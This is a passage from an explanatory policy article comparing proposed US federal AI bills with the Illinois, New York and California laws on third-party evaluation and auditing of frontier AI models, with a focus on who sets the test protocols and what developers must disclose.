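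Members of Congress want to move faster. Crowell & Moring say the FRONTIER Act shares many of the accord's principles, including independent third-party evaluation. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in December 2026, the revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

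None of these proposals is law, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January. The MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals would most clearly shift power away from developers, because a government that can refuse approval, or has its own staff inside the company, can insist on its own test. Congress has yet to settle the reporting rules that would determine whether readers learn whose test was used.

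### Illinois, New York and California

State legislatures have gone further than Congress, despite strong opposition from the Trump administration. California, New York and Illinois all impose transparency and safety duties on developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million, but only Illinois requires an outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

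New York's RAISE Act doesn't require developers to hire an outside evaluator, so it does little to help readers learn how an outsider tested a model. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is similar to New York's, sets out most clearly what developers must disclose about outside evaluators. When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

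A statement of the "extent" of involvement may include who chose the method, but it doesn't have to. For example, "An external evaluator ran two of our five tests" would probably be enough, even though it leaves out who wrote those two tests.

From 1 January 2028, the Illinois act requires large developers to hire an outside auditor each year to check that they comply with its section on safety frameworks, which includes a requirement to follow their own framework. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes this as confirming that companies comply "with their own standards". If such a law covered the flight agent, the developer could promise in its framework to test every version on 100 simple return trips with a pass mark of 90. An auditor who found that it had done so would correctly report substantial compliance.

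The audit is still useful, because without it a developer could publish an impressive framework and quietly ignore it. The act also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that quoted only the reassuring findings of an outside evaluation might break this rule even if it quoted them accurately.

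The act's rules on independence are quite good. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. The audit report must list the people who worked on it and their conflicts of interest, and describe the methodology and the kinds of information reviewed. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days, and describe each redaction and the reason for it as far as it safely can. OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts contain no comparable guarantees for readers.

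The Illinois audit requirement will probably apply to all of the largest developers, because they offer their models nationwide. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three states' laws a de facto national standard. A developer can satisfy the Illinois act by complying with an equivalent federal law or guidance document, but only if it also requires independent audits at least as strict as those in Illinois.

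California has chosen to regulate the evaluators. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September. Under one of them, SB 813 (text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* page, 2026), a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" that have shown they can assess AI risks. The agency must publish the criteria by 1 January 2028. Applicants must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. Once designated, they send the state a yearly report summarising their methods and any relevant changes in their funding.

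Of these laws, SB 813 comes closest to favouring evaluator-designed protocols, because it treats choosing metrics and methods as part of the evaluator's expertise. The bill moved in this direction quite late. The version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July (*SB 813*, 2026) would have created a state commission on AI safety standards. BSA, a software trade group, welcomed amendments of 24 August that removed the commission and the plan for state-set standards. Even so, an approved method doesn't have to appear in any particular report, and a designated organisation could presumably also run a developer's own test, so readers would still need a label on each result.

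The law also states that no company has to hire one of these organisations. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls it a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments in the announcement *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. That description is fair, but the law does not guarantee that any assessments will happen.

According to the official digest on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) page, from 2029 the law will let only registered auditors offer or carry out audits of the controls that companies need in order to comply with state law. Auditors may not seek or negotiate a job with a company while auditing it. METR disclosed that one of its evaluators was in such talks with Anthropic, although METR's voluntary assessment would probably not count as an audit under this law. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from joining a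 company within 12 months of auditing it, but the digest of the final law doesn't include this restriction. Dropping it makes it easier to hire auditors, but also lets an auditor seek a job with a company soon after giving it a favourable report.

### Whether assessment should be compulsory

Kokotajlo thinks that only a legal mandate would stop companies from dictating the terms of outside testing. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* similarly argues that, without mandates, the companies racing to release products also decide whether those products are safe. It compares them with drug companies, which must run clinical trials under a framework set by the Food and Drug Administration.

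The comparison with drug regulation is useful because drug companies usually run or pay for their own trials, but they can't decide alone what counts as adequate evidence. If the same reasoning applies to AI, who sets the standard may matter more than who runs the test, and a law that only required an outside tester would leave out the more important safeguard.

The European think tank interface asks why AI models should be exempt from independent assessment when syringes and boilers aren't. EU law already requires such assessment for medical devices and some machines, and very large online platforms face outside scrutiny every year. This is a good argument for having assessors, but a weaker one for expecting them to assess AI models well soon. Boiler inspectors can use settled methods for measuring pressure, while METR considers its own time-horizon estimates unreliable above 16 hours.

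Industry groups make use of that weakness. BSA calls a state framework for verification organisations premature, and the Frontier Model Forum supports third-party assessments "where appropriate", which leaves its members to decide when that is. The methods are immature, as BSA says, but developers already commission outside tests and cite them in their system cards. Waiting for better methods means letting those tests continue on the terms developers prefer.

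The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group that wants AI companies held to account, published *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* in September. In it, the group warns that a badly built assessment system could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites a 2021 New York City law that made employers audit AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change their behaviour much.

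That could happen with the flight agent. If a law required audits only of agents that buy tickets without human approval, the developer could avoid the audit by adding a confirmation button that nearly every customer clicks without reading. The agent would still make almost the same mistakes.

Illinois's audits cover only catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The law could be criticized for neglecting common harms, since a chatbot that harmed its users one at a time would fall outside that definition no matter how many it harmed. This limit is defensible in a law about catastrophes, as long as nobody advertises the audit as proof that a product is safe.

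Under California's SB 813, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system was audited under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The company can therefore show the court a favourable audit in its defence, and a jury may not realise how narrow the audit was. A plaintiff's lawyer would want to know who chose the audit's tasks, so a report that omits this helps the defendant.

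CDT's warning is a reason to write mandates carefully, but it doesn't show that voluntary testing works better. Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer can also choose a narrow scope, a friendly evaluator and an easy pass mark, or skip testing altogether. But a mandate solves only the problems its rules address. In Illinois, the developer will still pick and pay its auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the trial there changed the rules. The ban on payment by results doesn't stop the developer from hiring a more lenient auditor the next year.

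Illinois requires an outside evaluator but lets the developer write the standards. California lets an outside evaluator propose the method but doesn't require developers to use one. A law that combined Illinois's requirement with California's rule on methods, and had the state assign the evaluator, would address most of Kokotajlo's complaint. MLex (2026) expects California's laws to lead to further auditing requirements, so a law like this is possible.

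Requiring reports to say who set the protocol would be much easier. Illinois could add a few words to its rule on the "extent" of evaluators' involvement, so that developers also had to state who chose the tasks, the harness and the pass mark. The state agency that administers the act must send the legislature and the governor a report by January 2029, and every year after that, with any changes it recommends to the law. Developers can disclose this information before any change, and the act already encourages them to disclose more than the minimum.
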